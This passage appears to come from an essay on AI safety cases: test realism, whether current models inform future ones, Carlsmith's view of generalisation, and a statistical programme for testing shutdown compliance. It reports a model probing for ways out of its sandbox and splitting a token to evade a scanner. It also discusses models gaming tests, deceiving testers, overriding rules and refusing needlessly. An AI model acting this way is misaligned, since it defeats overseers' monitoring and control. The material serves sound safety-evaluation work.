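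Replays of real jobs are harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios are, although a replay can still differ from the original job. Limited release reduces this problem further because the work is real. OpenAI found its long-running model's failures this way and turned them into new tests. When the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. But limited release can support a safety argument only if the failures it exposes are small enough to survive.

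### Can today's systems tell us about later ones?

Optimists about control point out that developers have far more power over an AI system than an employer has over a person. Developers choose everything it reads, can try thousands of prompts on it without its knowledge, decide what its training rewards, and change its internal workings. They can also restore it to an earlier state after each experiment. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) don't show that AI is uncontrollable, because the model is following whoever steered it last. Optimists also noted that each of OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4 was more reliably aligned than the one before, and saw no strong reason for that trend to reverse.

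Many of these advantages are real, and OpenAI used some of them when it turned incidents into tests and retrained its model to remember instructions. But experience since then weakens the argument in several places. It's harder to run covert experiments on models that recognise tests. In its replays, OpenAI couldn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and because it couldn't rebuild the surroundings exactly. GPT-6.1 Astra broke the trend towards better alignment. Defending jailbreaks also means conceding that the wrong person can steer the model, which a safety argument has to rule out.

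Thane Ruthenis took nearly the opposite view in late 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. Ruthenis argued that the serious worry was always about systems that pursue goals in the world as people do, and can plan and deceive in private. On this view, language models seemed safe because they couldn't do this, and the same limit would keep them from ever making great discoveries. Removing that limit would also remove the reason for thinking them safe. A small design change might do this without anyone noticing its importance, and developers would go on believing that "LLMs are safe" after it had stopped being true.

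One reader replied that AI no smarter than people could still transform research, and might do all its serious planning in text that people can read. The reader gave this about a 15 per cent chance, while another put it much higher. The first reader also argued that careful experiments on current models could give significant evidence about later ones. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be the most accurate, but still saw little evidence that a future AGI will share the limits of present systems.

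OpenAI's long-running model counts against part of Ruthenis's argument and supports another part. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, so the forecast that language models would produce nothing really interesting now looks wrong. But earlier models had given up when they met the limits of a sandbox, and this one often kept looking for a way out. Evidence about how the earlier models behaved in sandboxes did not carry over to this more persistent model, much as Ruthenis had warned. OpenAI learned this from a current system and used it to improve the safeguards, so "nearly no data" is too strong.

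In a safety case, the developer could list the changes that would make old test results out of date, such as a new training method, a much longer time limit, access to new tools, or a large jump in ability, as part of the conditions of use. After any of these changes, the old results would still help testers decide what to test, but they would no longer show that the system passes.

### How much does the system have to get right?

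In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith asks how well good behaviour has to carry over to new situations. He wrote it shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he says he speaks only for himself. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI with strange motives and that this will be fatal.

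Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may well be strange, and that a system pursuing slightly wrong goals as hard as it could, with nobody able to correct it, would probably produce a nearly worthless future. But he doesn't think anybody needs to build such a system. He thinks the aim should be AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power or resist correction. That AI has to make acceptable choices on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every imaginable input.

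Carlsmith thinks that refusing forbidden actions is more like recognising cats in photographs than like producing the most catlike image possible. An image classifier may make odd mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use on new photographs. Producing the most catlike image is a harder test of its concept of a cat, because it magnifies any flaw in the concept. Similarly, an AI might learn "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty only in unusual cases, and still be honest wherever it matters.

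In the five-step argument, this supports requiring obedience in every state the system *will meet* rather than every possible state. Operators can also reduce the number of such states by limiting the system's access and tools, which Carlsmith calls "option control". A system could therefore be safe in one setting without being safe in general.

Carlsmith thinks that if future systems followed instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do, people could get a great deal of useful work from them, including on alignment. If a few copies went wrong on strange inputs, the others could help deal with them, unless a shared weakness made them all fail together. But he doesn't claim that today's reliability would be enough everywhere. He says standards should be radically higher for systems that might destroy the world than for image classifiers.

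Carlsmith also leaves some problems open. A system might behave well in safe situations in order to mislead its testers. It might obey the letter of a prohibition and find another harmful route, as OpenAI's model did when it split the token to get past the scanner. It might also give a prohibition so little weight that it breaks the rule when the task seems important enough, or so much weight that it becomes too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to turn down chances to take power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

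### A test programme the system could fail

A developer might make this claim about the coding agent:

*In jobs of up to 24 hours, with a named scaffold and set of tools, the agent causes no further change to any outside system from 60 seconds after an authorised stop. It fails to meet this standard less than once in 10,000 stops.*

Testers could then carry out the following programme, with every threshold fixed in advance.

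| Part of the claim | What the testers do | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Outsiders look for ways to cause damage that the developer hasn't listed | A serious outcome missing from the list |
| Remedy | Inspect files, accounts and running programs after each stop | The agent stops but leaves something unsafe |
| Obedience | Send 30,000 stops at random points in jobs sampled from real use | Seven or more failures, or a failure that recurs in one state |
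| Noticing | Plant dangerous runs without telling the reviewers | Too many harms occur before anyone sends a stop |
| Updates | Repeat the programme on every new version | A result worse than the limit or clearly worse than the last version's |
| Unauthorised steering | Give attackers a stated number of attempts and level of access | One successful attack |
| Realism | Compare obvious tests with replays of real jobs | More failures in the realistic runs |
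| Usefulness | Run the same jobs without a stop | The agent often halts or refuses for no reason |

If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 independent stops would produce three failures on average. It would produce none about 5 per cent of the time, and seven or more about 3 per cent of the time. A test with no failures would therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, seven or more failures would count against it, and one to six would leave it unproven. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure.

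These figures cover the whole mix of jobs. A developer who wants the same assurance for each of ten kinds of state, such as jobs in their twentieth hour or jobs with several agents working at once, would need 30,000 stops for each kind. Even 30,000 stops in total would occupy 1,000 machines for a month if every job ran for a full day. Testers could save time by restarting many trials from the same saved state, but those trials would not be fully independent, so each would provide less evidence.

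The programme should also include runs with any outside switch disabled. Otherwise, a reliable switch could hide the fact that the model ignores every instruction to stop, and the developer might apply the result to a product that has no switch. The testers have to report every attempt, including those on earlier versions. A developer who keeps making small changes and retesting will eventually get a clean run by luck, even if none of the changes made the agent more likely to stop.
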